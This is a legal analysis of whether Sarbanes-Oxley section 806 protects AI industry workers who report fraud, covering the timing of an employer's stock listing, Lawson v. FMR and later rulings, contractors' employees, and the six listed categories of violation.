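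Smaller developers such as Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and the French company Mistral appear to be private too. An employee can check any company in EDGAR, the SEC's free online database. A company that files annual reports there is probably covered, though some companies, like the one in *Flake*, file without having to. For a company about to list, EDGAR also has a notice giving the date its registration statement became effective.

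### Reports and dismissals around a listing

In this hypothetical example, a lab with the same dates as Anthropic dismisses an employee because she told her manager that the lab was showing investors inflated sales figures. The table shows her legal position, leaving aside claims under other laws and the lab's possible coverage as a contractor for public companies.

| Report | Dismissal | Claim under section 806 |
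|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | May 2026, before any filing | No |
| July 2026 | September 2026, after the confidential filing | No |
| November 2 | November 9, after the public filing | Almost certainly not |
| November 2 | The lab tells her on November 16 that her job will end on December 1 | Probably not |
| November 2 | December 1, after listing, with no earlier notice | Undecided, but she has the better argument |
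| November 23 | December 1 | Yes |

A claim over the November 9 dismissal fails because section 806, as Congress wrote it in 2002, does not cover a company whose registration statement is not yet effective. Many other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act apply to an "issuer", which the Act defines to include such a company. Section 806 does not use that word. It repeats the other two parts of the definition, on section 12 and section 15(d), and omits the part about pending filings. Congress evidently knew how to cover a company at the filing stage and chose not to in section 806. Lechner and colleagues give the working rule in a heading, "Registration Must Be Effective at Relevant Time".

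In the weeks before a listing, a lab finishes the accounts and business description that new investors will rely on. An employee who finds a false figure can help those investors most by reporting it then. But if the lab dismisses her at once, she has no claim under section 806, though she might if it waits until after the listing.

Under OSHA's regulations, the time limit for a complaint runs from the day when the employer has both decided to dismiss an employee and told her, and courts apply the same approach to other employment claims. If a court also used that day, here November 16, to decide whether the employer was covered, the lab would have dismissed her two days too early for section 806 to apply, even though she was still at work after the listing.

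No court appears to have decided whether an employee dismissed after a company lists can base a claim on a report she made before listing. The statute's wording favours the employee. It bars a company "with a class of securities registered under section 12" from discharging an employee "because of any lawful act done by the employee". A lab that has listed is such a company when it dismisses her, and this wording does not require it to have been public when she made the report.

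Her report must still concern one of the six listed violations, but a private company can commit some of them. The wire fraud statute applies to private companies, and Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, covers sales of their shares. But section 1348, the securities fraud statute, protects only trading in the securities of public companies.

The lab would reply that section 806, according to its caption, protects "employees of publicly traded companies", and that she was not one when she spoke to her manager. The Supreme Court gave that caption little weight in *Lawson*, when it held that a contractor's employees can qualify. The lab could also argue that Congress wanted to protect public investors, and that her report would have little to do with them if the inflated figures had misled only a few venture capital funds and the lab had corrected them before it listed. This argument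 would be much weaker if the same figures had gone into the prospectus, the document the lab gives to buyers of its new shares.

An employee who reported a problem before the listing can avoid most of the uncertainty by repeating the report in writing afterward, if the problem still exists. Her claim would then rest on a report to a company that was clearly covered. The lab might respond that it had already decided to dismiss her, but it would have to produce evidence of that.

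Retaliation can also continue after a dismissal, especially at private labs, where much of an employee's pay may consist of shares that are hard to sell. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Suppose a lab dismissed someone in September, listed in November and cancelled that person's shares in December because of an earlier report. The dismissal came too early for section 806 to apply, but the section could cover the cancellation, which came after the listing, because former workers count as employees. The former employee could file a complaint about the cancellation alone, although a court would first have to accept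 that the shares were part of the terms of employment.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

Devin Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and was soon promoted to a leadership position. He says he pressed for safety measures on the company's chatbot, Grok, and that his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected them. According to his lawsuit, Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. xAI and SpaceX had not responded to the suit when Claims Journal published the Reuters account, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Kim has since become president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

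He sued xAI and SpaceX in a California state court on June 9, 2026, for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law. SpaceX's registration became effective two days later.

A section 806 claim would have been very difficult for Kim, who sued under California law. Neither xAI nor SpaceX was a public company in September 2025, and SpaceX's later listing does not change an employer's status on the day it dismissed someone. The 180-day deadline for a complaint to OSHA had also passed by the end of March 2026. According to his lawsuit, Kim complained that neglect of safety would lead xAI to break the law, "from fomenting discrimination to proliferating weapons of mass destruction". Neither example is fraud on shareholders or a breach of an SEC rule.

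State law can protect employees before their company lists. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees of both private and public companies, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. Employees keep such rights after their employer lists, so an xAI engineer dismissed today could bring both state and Sarbanes-Oxley claims if the engineer's report met the requirements of each.

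### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act of May 2025 (S. 1792 in the Senate, H.R. 3460 in the House) would give AI workers a federal claim whether or not their employer is publicly listed. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower section. None of these had become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

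The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Gitau and colleagues explain that these workers could report a breach of any federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could therefore warn the government about a dangerous model without having to find a false statement to investors.

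Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording about an appropriate response. Under that wording, an employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had responded inadequately, and the company could cite almost any measure it had taken as a defence. They say no other federal whistleblower law requires this. Their concern seems justified, since AI companies usually have some safety process they could cite.

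Employees would also have far more time to bring a claim. The deadline would be six years after the retaliation, or three years after they discovered the important facts if that is later, up to a maximum of ten years. Someone in Kim's position, who acted nine months after his dismissal, would have met it. But courts generally presume that a new law does not apply to earlier events, so the bill would probably not help people dismissed before it passed.

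The bill would make a lab's stock market listing largely irrelevant for reports about dangerous models, but perhaps not for reports of ordinary financial fraud. If an accountant at a private lab reported that managers had counted revenue from an unsigned contract, she would have to show that the fraud was related to AI, or that it happened in the course of developing, deploying or using AI. A court might accept that if the contract was for access to a model, but probably not if it was for office space the lab was subletting. At a listed lab, section 806 would cover a report about either contract.

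A listing would still affect what an employee could recover, too. The bill provides for double back pay, but Sayidali and colleagues warn that it leaves unclear whether a lab retaliates by cancelling an employee's shares. They also warn that a court might treat the value of a private company's shares as speculative. Shares in a listed company have a market price, so at least their value would be easy to prove.

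## Workers employed by contractors of public companies

Section 806 also binds any "contractor" or "subcontractor" of a public company, so a private company can be a covered employer because of its work for a public one. This matters to a large part of the AI workforce, including people who label training data for outsourcing firms, test models for outside evaluators, work inside big technology companies through staffing agencies, or work for private labs that sell models to public companies. The Supreme Court held in 2014 that employees of private contractors to public companies can bring claims. In several later decisions, courts narrowed that ruling by asking whose fraud the employee reported and whether the employee learned of it through the work for the public company.

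### Two employees at Fidelity

Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies in the Fidelity group, which manages a large family of mutual funds. The funds had to file reports with the SEC, so they were public companies under section 806, but like nearly all mutual funds they had no employees. They paid Fidelity's management companies, which the courts called FMR, to choose the investments, write the reports to shareholders and prepare the SEC filings.

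Lawson spent 14 years at FMR and became a senior director of finance. She believed FMR was overstating what it cost to run the funds. Suppose a fund pays its manager $50 million a year for work that costs the manager $30 million. The manager keeps 40% of the fee as profit, and the fund's directors might well ask for a lower fee. If the manager reports costs of $42 million instead, its profit appears to be only 16%, so the directors have less reason to complain and the fund's shareholders go on paying the higher fee.

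*Up in the Air* (McCarthy, 2014) reports that Lawson took her concerns to Fidelity's general counsel and to the SEC. After she complained to OSHA of retaliation, a supervisor advised her to take a "sabbatical". She resigned later in 2007 and said that constant harassment had made the job intolerable. The law can treat such a resignation as a dismissal, known as constructive discharge. Zang, who managed several of the funds, had objected to a draft SEC filing that he thought was misleading about how the company paid its managers. He said FMR fired him in 2005 for objecting.

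FMR asked the court to dismiss both suits, arguing that section 806 protected only the employees of public companies. The district court refused in 2010, though it protected contractors' employees only when they reported fraud against shareholders. In 2012 a divided First Circuit reversed. The majority accepted that FMR was a contractor and so could not retaliate against "an employee", but read those words to mean an employee of the public company. On this reading, which the U.S. Department of Labor quotes at length, Congress listed contractors to stop them from harassing a public company's own staff. The court also relied heavily on the section's title and caption, which refer to publicly traded companies.

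A few months later the Administrative Review Board took the opposite view in the case of Thomas Spinner. Spinner was an internal auditor at David Landau & Associates, a private contractor for the listed property company S.L. Green Realty. In the autumn of 2008 he reported weaknesses in S.L. Green's internal controls and problems reconciling its accounts, and Landau then fired him, according to Venable (2012). A Labor Department judge rejected his claim because Landau was a private company. The Board reversed that ruling and openly disagreed with the First Circuit. The Supreme Court took up Lawson and Zang's case to settle the disagreement.

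### The argument from "an employee"

Lawson and Zang won by six votes to three in March 2014. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, reduced the long sentence in section 806 to its essential words: no contractor may discharge an employee. In ordinary English, "an employee" here means the contractor's own employee. FMR's reading required the Court to add "of a public company" after "an employee", but Congress had written "of such company" earlier in the same sentence, where it wanted that limit.

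The rest of section 806 fits this reading, as Ginsburg showed. Employers discharge, demote and suspend their own staff, but a contractor can rarely do these things to a client's staff. An employee who wins can get the job back with the same seniority, which only the employer can provide. If the section stopped contractors only from punishing their clients' employees, the word "contractor" would have almost no effect.

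FMR's lawyers suggested that Congress had been thinking of firms that carry out dismissals for other companies, like the one George Clooney's character works for in the film *Up in the Air*. Ginsburg replied that a company that chooses whom to dismiss is liable no matter who delivers the news. She also saw no sign that Congress had been worried about such firms.

Congress was very worried about Enron's outside firms. Two of the four examples of retaliation cited by the Senate committee involved Andersen and UBS PaineWebber, and UBS fired a financial adviser within hours of a complaint from Enron's executives. Sarbanes-Oxley also requires lawyers and accountants who work for public companies to report misconduct, and no other part of the Act protects them if their firms retaliate. FMR's reading of the Act would also have left the mutual fund industry without protected employees, though investment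 advisers then managed $14.7 trillion for nearly 94 million people.

McCarthy, writing just before the decision, thought the Court should rule for FMR. He conceded that the plain words allowed the broader reading, but saw no indication that Congress wanted to protect employees of private companies. The committee's interest in Andersen and UBS is fairly strong evidence that Congress did want to protect them.

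### The babysitter and the cleaning firm

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Samuel Alito. She pointed out that section 806 binds a public company's officers and employees as well as its contractors. If "an employee" means an employee of anyone on that list, the term includes household workers employed by the company's staff.

In Sotomayor's best-known example, which JD Supra quotes, a parent who works at the local Walmart stops employing a babysitter after he says that the parent's teenage son may have taken part in an internet purchase fraud. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, the babysitter could bring a federal case. Zuckerman Spaeder's *A Look at the Concurring and Dissenting Opinions* gives another version, in which a babysitter can sue if the parent is a checkout clerk at PetSmart, then a public company, but not at Petco, then private. Sotomayor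 found the text "deeply ambiguous" and thought such results were a good reason to choose the narrower meaning.

Ginsburg accepted that, grammatically, her reading covered the babysitter. She thought the problem was largely theoretical because few household workers would come across evidence of corporate fraud and understand it. She added that Congress could amend the law if she was wrong. The Labor Department had treated contractors' employees as protected for almost ten years, yet FMR and its supporters could not find one such employee who had brought a claim unrelated to shareholder fraud during that period.

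Sotomayor's other example is closer to the AI industry. A small firm cleans the local Starbucks and also works for a private company. One of its workers reports that the private company sent the firm a fraudulent invoice, and the firm demotes the worker. The report has nothing to do with Starbucks, but the firm is a Starbucks contractor and section 806 covers reports of mail fraud. Many AI suppliers also have both public and private clients.

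Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the majority's reading of the text but objected to its use of committee reports. He also rejected the suggestion that courts might later protect contractors' employees only when they report shareholder fraud. That limit might be good policy, he wrote, but it had "no basis whatsoever in the statute's text". Under his reading, a contractor's cleaner has a claim if the report met the other requirements of section 806.

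### Limits the Court left open

The majority mentioned several ways to prevent claims like the babysitter's and the cleaner's but adopted none of them. Lawson and Zang's lawyers proposed defining a "contractor" as someone whose work under the contract lasts for a significant period. A federal appeals court had already said in 2010 that a business doesn't come under section 806 by buying a box of rubber bands from Walmart.

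The federal government's lawyers proposed protecting only reports about the firm's work as a contractor for the public company, "not the contractor in some other capacity". They added that the employee should be in a position to detect the kinds of fraud that section 806 lists. The cleaner would lose under this test because the invoice came from a different client.

SCOTUSblog's *Coverage of SOX whistleblower protection is no longer Up in the Air* says the Court saw no need to choose because Lawson and Zang had brought a "mainstream" case. Both had reported matters that directly affected the funds' shareholders. The Court allowed their suits to continue but did not decide whether FMR had retaliated. The Department of Labor's list of court decisions, *Sarbanes-Oxley Act, § 806*, shows that Lawson and FMR were still in court in 2021, when a Massachusetts judge ruled on whether the earlier litigation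 barred her new claims.

### How later decisions narrowed the ruling

The first important limit came three months after the Supreme Court's decision. Leo Gibney worked for Evolution Marketing Research, a private consulting firm whose clients included the drug company Merck. According to a JD Supra summary, he told Evolution's chief operating officer and general counsel that a plan approved by the firm's principals would lead to fraudulent billing of a publicly traded client. His employment ended in November 2011, and he said Evolution had fired him for reporting the plan.

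A federal court in Pennsylvania dismissed Gibney's claim in June 2014. According to ArentFox Schiff, no court had decided the question before. The court held that section 806 protects reports of fraud by a public company, whereas Gibney had reported fraud against one. It recognised that overbilling Merck could also hurt Merck's shareholders, but reasoned that if such harm were enough, section 806 would become a general law against retaliation by any private firm that does business with a public company.

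The decision is hard to reconcile with Lawson's case. FMR was also a contractor that had allegedly overcharged its public client, and the Supreme Court treated her claim as a standard one. A court could distinguish the two cases because FMR ran the funds and wrote their disclosures, so its misconduct was in practice the funds' misconduct, whereas Merck had its own managers and accountants and was only a customer. The distinction is sensible, but section 806 does not contain it. Sending false invoices by e-mail can be wire fraud, which section 806 lists, and Gibney's report would have qualified for protection under Scalia's reading.

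In September 2015 a federal judge in the Northern District of New York set out a stricter test in *Anthony v. The Northwestern Mutual Life Insurance Company et al*. Mary Anthony worked for Tronco Financial, a private firm that sold Northwestern Mutual's funds. According to the National Law Review, she told Tronco's managers that its representatives were accepting trades without proper registration, keeping pre-filled forms and using unapproved advertisements. She sued Tronco and several Northwestern companies, saying Tronco had dismissed her because she kept raising these problems.

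Judge Kahn held that a report by a contractor's employee must relate to the services that the contractor provides to the public company and must concern fraud by the public company, "whether committed by the public company itself or through its contractors". He wrote that this limits section 806 to cases where the contractor's employee is "functionally acting as an employee of a public company" and witnesses its fraud in that role. Anthony lost because her reports concerned only Tronco's own conduct. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also reads the decision as requiring that the services last for a significant period, the limit that Lawson and Zang's lawyers had suggested.

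Anthony appealed, but the case ended in December 2015 when the Second Circuit approved an agreement to withdraw the appeal, so the court never reviewed Kahn's test.

The National Law Review article argues that both decisions go too far. In its example, a public company is about to buy a private one that has hidden its debts, and a consultant hired by the buyer to review the deal discovers them. Because the public company is the victim, the rule in Gibney's case would not protect the consultant. Yet the buyer's shareholders would lose money through accounting fraud, the kind of harm that led Congress to pass the law.

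In 2019, the Administrative Review Board considered weaker business ties in *Griffo v. Book Dog Books*. Griffo was the chief financial officer of a private textbook company that sold books through Amazon and had a line of credit from PNC Bank, both public companies. Amazon also had a contractual right to buy some of the textbook company's shares. Griffo complained to PNC and others about inconsistencies in the company's finances and inventory, and the company dismissed him.

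The Board held that a contractor "must actually perform a service for a publicly traded company" (Department of Labor, 2019). Book Dog Books was only a customer of Amazon and PNC. The Board observed that nearly every business buys telephone services, insurance or banking from public companies, and that Congress could not have meant to cover all of them. It added that even if the firm had intended to defraud Amazon, the link to shareholder harm was too remote. Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, welcomed the decision as a necessary limit on the Supreme Court's ruling.

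The requirement to perform a service is easier to defend than the limits from Pennsylvania and New York, because it gives "contractor" something like its everyday meaning, whereas the other two decisions add conditions about the content of the report. District court rulings don't bind other judges, so an employee in California could ask a court to reject those conditions and rely on the text, as Scalia did. *Murray* would support that argument, because there too the Supreme Court refused to add a requirement that Congress had not written. But an AI worker deciding whether to make a report should expect the employer to cite both conditions, and a judge might well apply them.

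Decisions from before 2014 are a poor guide. In *Brady v. Calyon Securities* (2005), for example, a New York court rejected a claim by an equity analyst at a private broker-dealer that acted for public companies. The court reasoned, in a passage the U.S. Department of Labor quotes, that section 806 lists contractors and agents only because they might retaliate on a public company's behalf. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2014. The New York court was also concerned that the law would cover any local law firm with one listed client, which is much the same concern as in the Pennsylvania case.

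### Independent contractors

The Supreme Court protected a contractor's employees but did not say that the contractor itself can sue its client. This distinction decided the case of Robert Moody Jr., who owned a Texas insurance agency that sold policies for American National Insurance Company. Moody sat on the company's advisory board. He accused the company's officers and directors of violating SEC rules and brought a related shareholder suit. The company then cancelled the agency's contracts, removed him from the advisory board and announced it would end the agency's office lease.

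In *Moody v. American National Insurance Company*, Brown (2020), a federal district judge, dismissed Moody's claim because the person who sues must be an employee of whoever retaliated. Moody called himself the "functional equivalent of an employee", but Brown replied that Congress had written "an employee". Moody also relied on the Labor Department's regulation, which defines "employee" to include anyone "whose employment could be affected by a covered person". Brown said the Supreme Court had not adopted that definition.

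In *Moody v. American National Insurance Company* (2021), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of Moody's suit. The judges distinguished Spinner's case because his own employer had fired him, while Moody's complaint was about a client. They did not publish the opinion as precedent, so later courts, even in Texas, are generally free to disagree with it.

An earlier ruling, *Grimm v. Best Buy* (2017), went the other way when a magistrate judge in Minnesota described an independent contractor as an employee for the purposes of section 806. As Brown noted, the judge did not explain why, and Grimm's claim failed for other reasons. Neither side has much authority behind it, but the ruling in Moody's case is better reasoned and has an appeals court's approval.

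The regulation's broad definition also carries less legal weight than it once did. McCarthy lists several appeals courts that had deferred to the Labor Department's interpretation of section 806. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. A judge may still find the regulation persuasive, but an employee can't count on that.

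A freelance consultant with an assistant is a "contractor" and must not punish the assistant for reporting a client's fraud. But if the consultant reports the same fraud and the client ends the contract, the consultant probably has no claim. A person whose contract says "freelance" may still be an employee in law if the client supervises them every day, because courts in other employment cases usually look at who controls the work. Moody lost partly because he offered no facts showing such control.

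### A data labeller at an outsourcing firm

None of the decisions above involved AI work, so the answers for the four workers below are inferences from those decisions. The answers also assume that the conduct is a listed violation and that the worker reports it to a listed recipient.

Suppose a woman in Texas works for a private outsourcing firm, on a team that rates chatbot answers for Google under a two-year contract. The firm is very likely a contractor under the Board's rule because it performs a continuing service for a subsidiary of Alphabet. Whether she is protected from retaliation by the firm then depends on what she reports. If Google were a private company, the firm would not be covered on this basis.

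| What she reports | Whose fraud it is | Learned through the Google contract? | Is she protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet tells investors that people check every medical answer in a test, but her team stopped checking in March | Alphabet's | Yes | Probably |
| Her firm bills Google for 10,000 hours of work when its staff worked 7,000 | Her firm's, against Google | Yes | Probably not, if the court follows *Gibney* |
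| Her firm invents ratings, and Alphabet unknowingly gives investors accuracy figures based on them | Her firm's, with an effect on Alphabet's investors | Yes | Uncertain |
| Another client, a private lab, lies to its own investors | The private lab's | No | Probably not, if the court follows *Anthony* |

The invented ratings are the hardest case. If the firm only wanted Google to keep paying, this looks like the fraud that Gibney reported, and the harm to investors is a side effect. But Ginsburg warned against leaving contractors' employees unprotected when they report a plan to defraud a public company's investors, "even a scheme engineered entirely by the contractor". The labeller's claim would be much stronger if the firm knew that Alphabet would publish the figures. She could also argue that the false figures in Alphabet's reports were a problem with Alphabet's own disclosures, whoever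 caused them.

A labeller often sees only a small part of a project. She may know that her team stopped checking medical answers but not what Alphabet has told investors or whether a second team took over the checks. She would need some basis for connecting what she saw with a violation listed in the statute. The same would apply if her team worked for Meta.

Many other labellers are less likely to be protected. Some find work through online platforms that classify them as self-employed, and under the reasoning in Moody's case they would have to show that they are really employees of the platform. Labellers who work in countries such as Kenya or the Philippines almost certainly have no claim, because of the rulings on staff abroad.

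### A safety tester at an outside evaluator

Spinner, an auditor, is the closest parallel to a tester at a private evaluation firm. Both examine a public company from outside, under a contract, and may find things the company would prefer investors not to hear.

Suppose a listed lab pays the firm to test a new model, and in 30 of 100 attempts the model gives the tester useful help with a dangerous weapon. The lab then tells investors that outside tests found no serious risk. The tester tells her manager that the statement is false, and the firm dismisses her for fear of losing the client. She meets both of Kahn's conditions because the alleged fraud is the lab's and she knows about it only because of the contract. Her position is therefore about as strong as that of any contractor's employee. It is harder to determine whether the statement about safety broke a law on the list.

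Her position is weaker if she reports her own firm. If the firm claims to have run 500 tests when it ran 50, it has cheated the lab, as Evolution allegedly planned to cheat Merck. A court would be more likely to protect her if the lab knew about the missing tests and still quoted the results to investors, because the lab would then be taking part in the deception.

Whether an evaluator counts as a contractor also depends on how it works with the lab. An evaluator that pays for ordinary access to a model and publishes its own findings is just a customer. Some evaluators receive early access without payment and give the lab a report before release. They arguably perform a service, since the lab uses the results, but a court might not call them contractors if they have no duty to do any particular work. Whether the evaluator is a charity probably makes no difference.

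If the evaluator's only client is OpenAI, it has no client that is a public company. But section 806 also covers subcontractors, and the evaluator might be a subcontractor of Microsoft if OpenAI had promised Microsoft an outside test of a model it was supplying and hired the evaluator to perform it. The argument is much weaker for tests that OpenAI commissions for its own purposes.

The lab may also retaliate. If it cancels the evaluator's contract because of a critical report, the evaluator is in Moody's position and probably can't sue. But if the evaluator fires the tester at the lab's request, the tester has a claim against the evaluator. UBS similarly dismissed an employee because Enron complained, which Ginsburg cited as an example of what Congress wanted to prevent.

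### An agency worker inside Microsoft

Agency workers can do the same work as a public company's own staff, alongside them, for years. Suppose a staffing agency in Seattle places an employee on a Microsoft team that measures how often an AI assistant gives wrong answers. He sees a manager delete failed tests before the results go into a presentation for investors, and he objects. A week later, Microsoft ends his placement, and the agency stops paying him because it has no other work for him.

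The agency provides a service to Microsoft by supplying it with staff. He saw suspected fraud by Microsoft while doing the work the agency sent him to do. He fits Kahn's description of someone "functionally acting as an employee of a public company" almost exactly. The difficulty is deciding which company retaliated.

The agency is clearly his employer, but it may not have known about his objection. If it dismissed him only because Microsoft no longer wanted him, he will struggle to prove that his objection played a part in the agency's decision. His case is better if Microsoft told the agency why it was sending him back, because the agency would then have dismissed him knowing that he had lost the placement for reporting suspected fraud.

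Microsoft made the decision that led to him losing his job, but under Brown's reasoning he can sue Microsoft only if he was its employee. He could argue that he had two employers, because Microsoft chose his tasks, set his hours and judged his work. Moody couldn't make this argument because he ran his own business. The Administrative Review Board's decision in *Charles v. Profit Investment Management* (2011) also supports him. In that case, a woman worked for a private company that claimed sole control over her employment. The Board didn't accept that this claim settled the matter, because a public company might in fact have employed her, or its representatives might have been able to affect her job.

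That decision relied on the Labor Department's broad definition of an employee, so a federal court might not follow it. An agency worker would be wise to name both companies in the complaint to OSHA within the 180-day limit. A claim against Microsoft is plausible if it controlled his daily work, but less certain than a permanent Microsoft employee's claim.

### An OpenAI engineer whose employer supplies Microsoft

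OpenAI is a private lab, and Microsoft's minority stake probably doesn't make it a covered affiliate. The contractor argument depends instead on what OpenAI does for Microsoft. OpenAI supplies models that Microsoft builds into its products and sells to its cloud customers.

Several of the ties between the two companies don't make OpenAI a contractor of Microsoft. Buying computing power from Microsoft only makes OpenAI a customer, as Book Dog Books was of PNC. Receiving an investment doesn't make a company a contractor either. Amazon's right to buy shares in Book Dog Books didn't affect the outcome of that case, and although Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is far more substantial, owning part of a business is not the same as receiving a service from it.

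OpenAI's supply of models to Microsoft is a better basis for treating it as a contractor. OpenAI might reply that it licenses finished technology, which is more like selling a product than performing a service. The engineer could answer that OpenAI also spends years updating the models, fixing faults and helping Microsoft run them. A court would probably accept that OpenAI is a contractor for at least that part of its business, though the Board's words "at a minimum" allow further conditions.

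The engineer would still have to report the right kind of fraud. If OpenAI exaggerated its revenue to its own investors, a report about that would concern OpenAI's own fraud and have nothing to do with the models it supplies to Microsoft. Microsoft is one of those investors, so its shareholders could also be harmed. That gives the engineer an argument under the statute's text, but the decisions in *Gibney* and *Anthony* both weigh against it.

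Suppose instead that OpenAI gave Microsoft false test results so that Microsoft would accept a model. The engineer's report now concerns the service, but Microsoft is the victim, so *Gibney* is still an obstacle to the claim. The engineer would have the strongest claim if OpenAI sent Microsoft accurate results showing that the model had failed a security test, and Microsoft told its investors that the model had passed. If the engineer prepared those results, the engineer learned of Microsoft's suspected fraud through the contract, and OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss the engineer for reporting it, even though OpenAI is not publicly traded.

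Such cases are probably rare, because most OpenAI staff know far more about OpenAI than about what Microsoft or its other listed customers tell their shareholders. An engineer who builds a system for a listed bank might see evidence of fraud in the bank's records, but an engineer who trains the underlying model would not. The contractor argument gives staff at a private lab some protection when they report a customer's fraud, but very little when they report fraud by the lab itself.

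Anthropic employees dismissed shortly before the company went public could try the same argument, since Anthropic was already supplying models to Amazon and Google. They would face the same difficulty if their reports were about Anthropic.

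## The kinds of wrongdoing a report must concern

Section 806 protects a report by an employee of a covered company only if the report concerns one of the six violations that the section lists. An unguarded machine or unpaid overtime may well violate federal law, but neither is on the list. The employee must prove a reasonable belief that a listed violation had taken place or soon would, but doesn't have to prove the violation itself. Judges have disagreed since the early years of the Act about how closely that belief must match the list.

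### The six categories

The text of section 806 on GovInfo identifies the four fraud statutes only by number, so an employee has to look elsewhere to learn what they forbid.

| Violation | What the law forbids | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mail fraud (section 1341) | Using the post or a courier in a scheme to cheat someone of money or property through an important lie | A furniture maker posts bills for repairs it never did |
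| Wire fraud (section 1343) | The same kind of scheme, using phone calls, e-mail or the internet across state lines | A hotel chain e-mails guests in other states invented charges for damage |
| Bank fraud (section 1344) | A scheme to cheat a bank, or to obtain its money or property with lies | A builder borrows against houses it has already sold |
| Securities fraud (section 1348) | A scheme to cheat someone in connection with a public company's securities, or to obtain money or property with lies in a purchase or sale of them | A drug company hides a failed trial while it sells new shares |
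| Breach of an SEC rule or regulation | Whatever the particular rule forbids, with or without fraud | A retailer files its annual report three weeks late |
| Breach of a federal law relating to fraud against shareholders | Whatever the particular law forbids | A chief executive knowingly certifies false accounts |

The four fraud statutes are criminal laws, and all require intent to deceive. A company that overcharges its customers because of a software error has not committed fraud, but it might have if managers found the error and hid it to keep the money.

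Mail and wire fraud also require a scheme to take money or property, as the Second Circuit noted in *Nielsen v. AECOM Technology Corporation* (2014). A hospital that lies about its waiting times only to avoid bad publicity has probably committed neither. In May 2025 the Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in *Kousisis v. United States*. A painting contractor had won public work in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business that was actually a front. He argued that the state had lost nothing, because it got the painting it paid for. The Court held that a lie that induces someone to pay can be wire fraud even if the liar doesn't mean to leave the victim poorer. Although *Kousisis* was not a whistleblower case, an employee who reports that a company tricked customers into buying something at a fair price now has better grounds for calling it fraud.

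SEC rules cover financial reports, bookkeeping, internal controls and cybersecurity disclosures, among other things. The rules on cybersecurity disclosures are relevant to Baig v. Meta, a 2025 suit by a former head of security at WhatsApp. For people who work with a company's accounts, violations of SEC rules are often the easiest category to use because a company can break many of the rules without committing fraud.

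In California and the other western states, the category covers rules the SEC writes but not statutes the SEC enforces. The Ninth Circuit set this limit in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019). Bio-Rad's top lawyer had reported suspected bribery in China. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids such bribery, but it is a statute, so the court set aside the section 806 verdict in his favor. An employee who suspects a bribe therefore has reason to check how the company recorded it as well. Recording it as "consulting fees" could break an SEC rule against falsifying a company's books.

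The best-known SEC rule is Rule 10b-5, which bans deception in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. An investor who sues under it has to prove six things:

1. The defendant made a false statement, or left something out, on a point that was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.
2. The defendant did so knowingly or with extreme carelessness, which lawyers call scienter.
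3. The deception had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The deception caused the loss.

The last three concern the investor's loss, and the SEC doesn't have to prove them when it brings a case itself. But some courts have used the full list to judge whether an employee's suspicion of fraud was reasonable.

### Fraud on people other than shareholders

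If a receptionist at the hotel chain in the table tells her manager that the company is inventing damage charges, she has reported wire fraud, but the victims are guests, not shareholders. Whether section 806 protects her may depend on its last few words. The section lists four fraud statutes, then "any rule or regulation" that the SEC has made, and finally "any provision of Federal law relating to fraud against shareholders". The phrase "relating to fraud against shareholders" might limit only the final category or all six.

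Employers argue that the words "relating to fraud against shareholders" limit all six categories of wrongdoing. Congress passed the Act after Enron to protect investors, and wire fraud covers most dishonest business dealings, since nearly every business uses e-mail. Without the limit, section 806 would be a general whistleblower law for fraud at listed companies, whoever the victims were. The grammar can also support employers. Most readers would take a notice about "doctors, nurses or porters employed by the hospital" to mean only the hospital's own doctors.

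A federal court in Illinois accepted this reading in *Bishop v. PCS Administration* (2006). The same year, the Administrative Review Board decided *Platone v. FLYi*, and a Labor Department judge later relied on it to require that the reported conduct be "of a type that would be adverse to investors' interests".

The Administrative Review Board rejected that reading in *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011). It relied on the rule of the last antecedent, under which a closing phrase normally describes only the item just before it. The Board also noted that mail, wire and bank fraud are not limited to fraud on shareholders, and that other sections of the same part of the Act deal with crimes such as destroying evidence in any federal investigation. Two federal courts had already reached this conclusion in *Reyna v. ConAgra Foods* (2007) and *O'Mahony v. Accenture* (2008). The Tenth Circuit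 followed in *Lockheed Martin v. Administrative Review Board* (2013), where an employee had reported that a vice-president seemed to be spending company money on private relationships.

The broader reading, under which a report need not concern fraud against shareholders, is more convincing. If every report had to concern such fraud, the final category would already cover most of the list, and Congress would have had little reason to name bank fraud, whose victims are banks. The comparison with the hospital notice is weak because section 806 repeats "any" before the last category, which makes that category look like a separate item.

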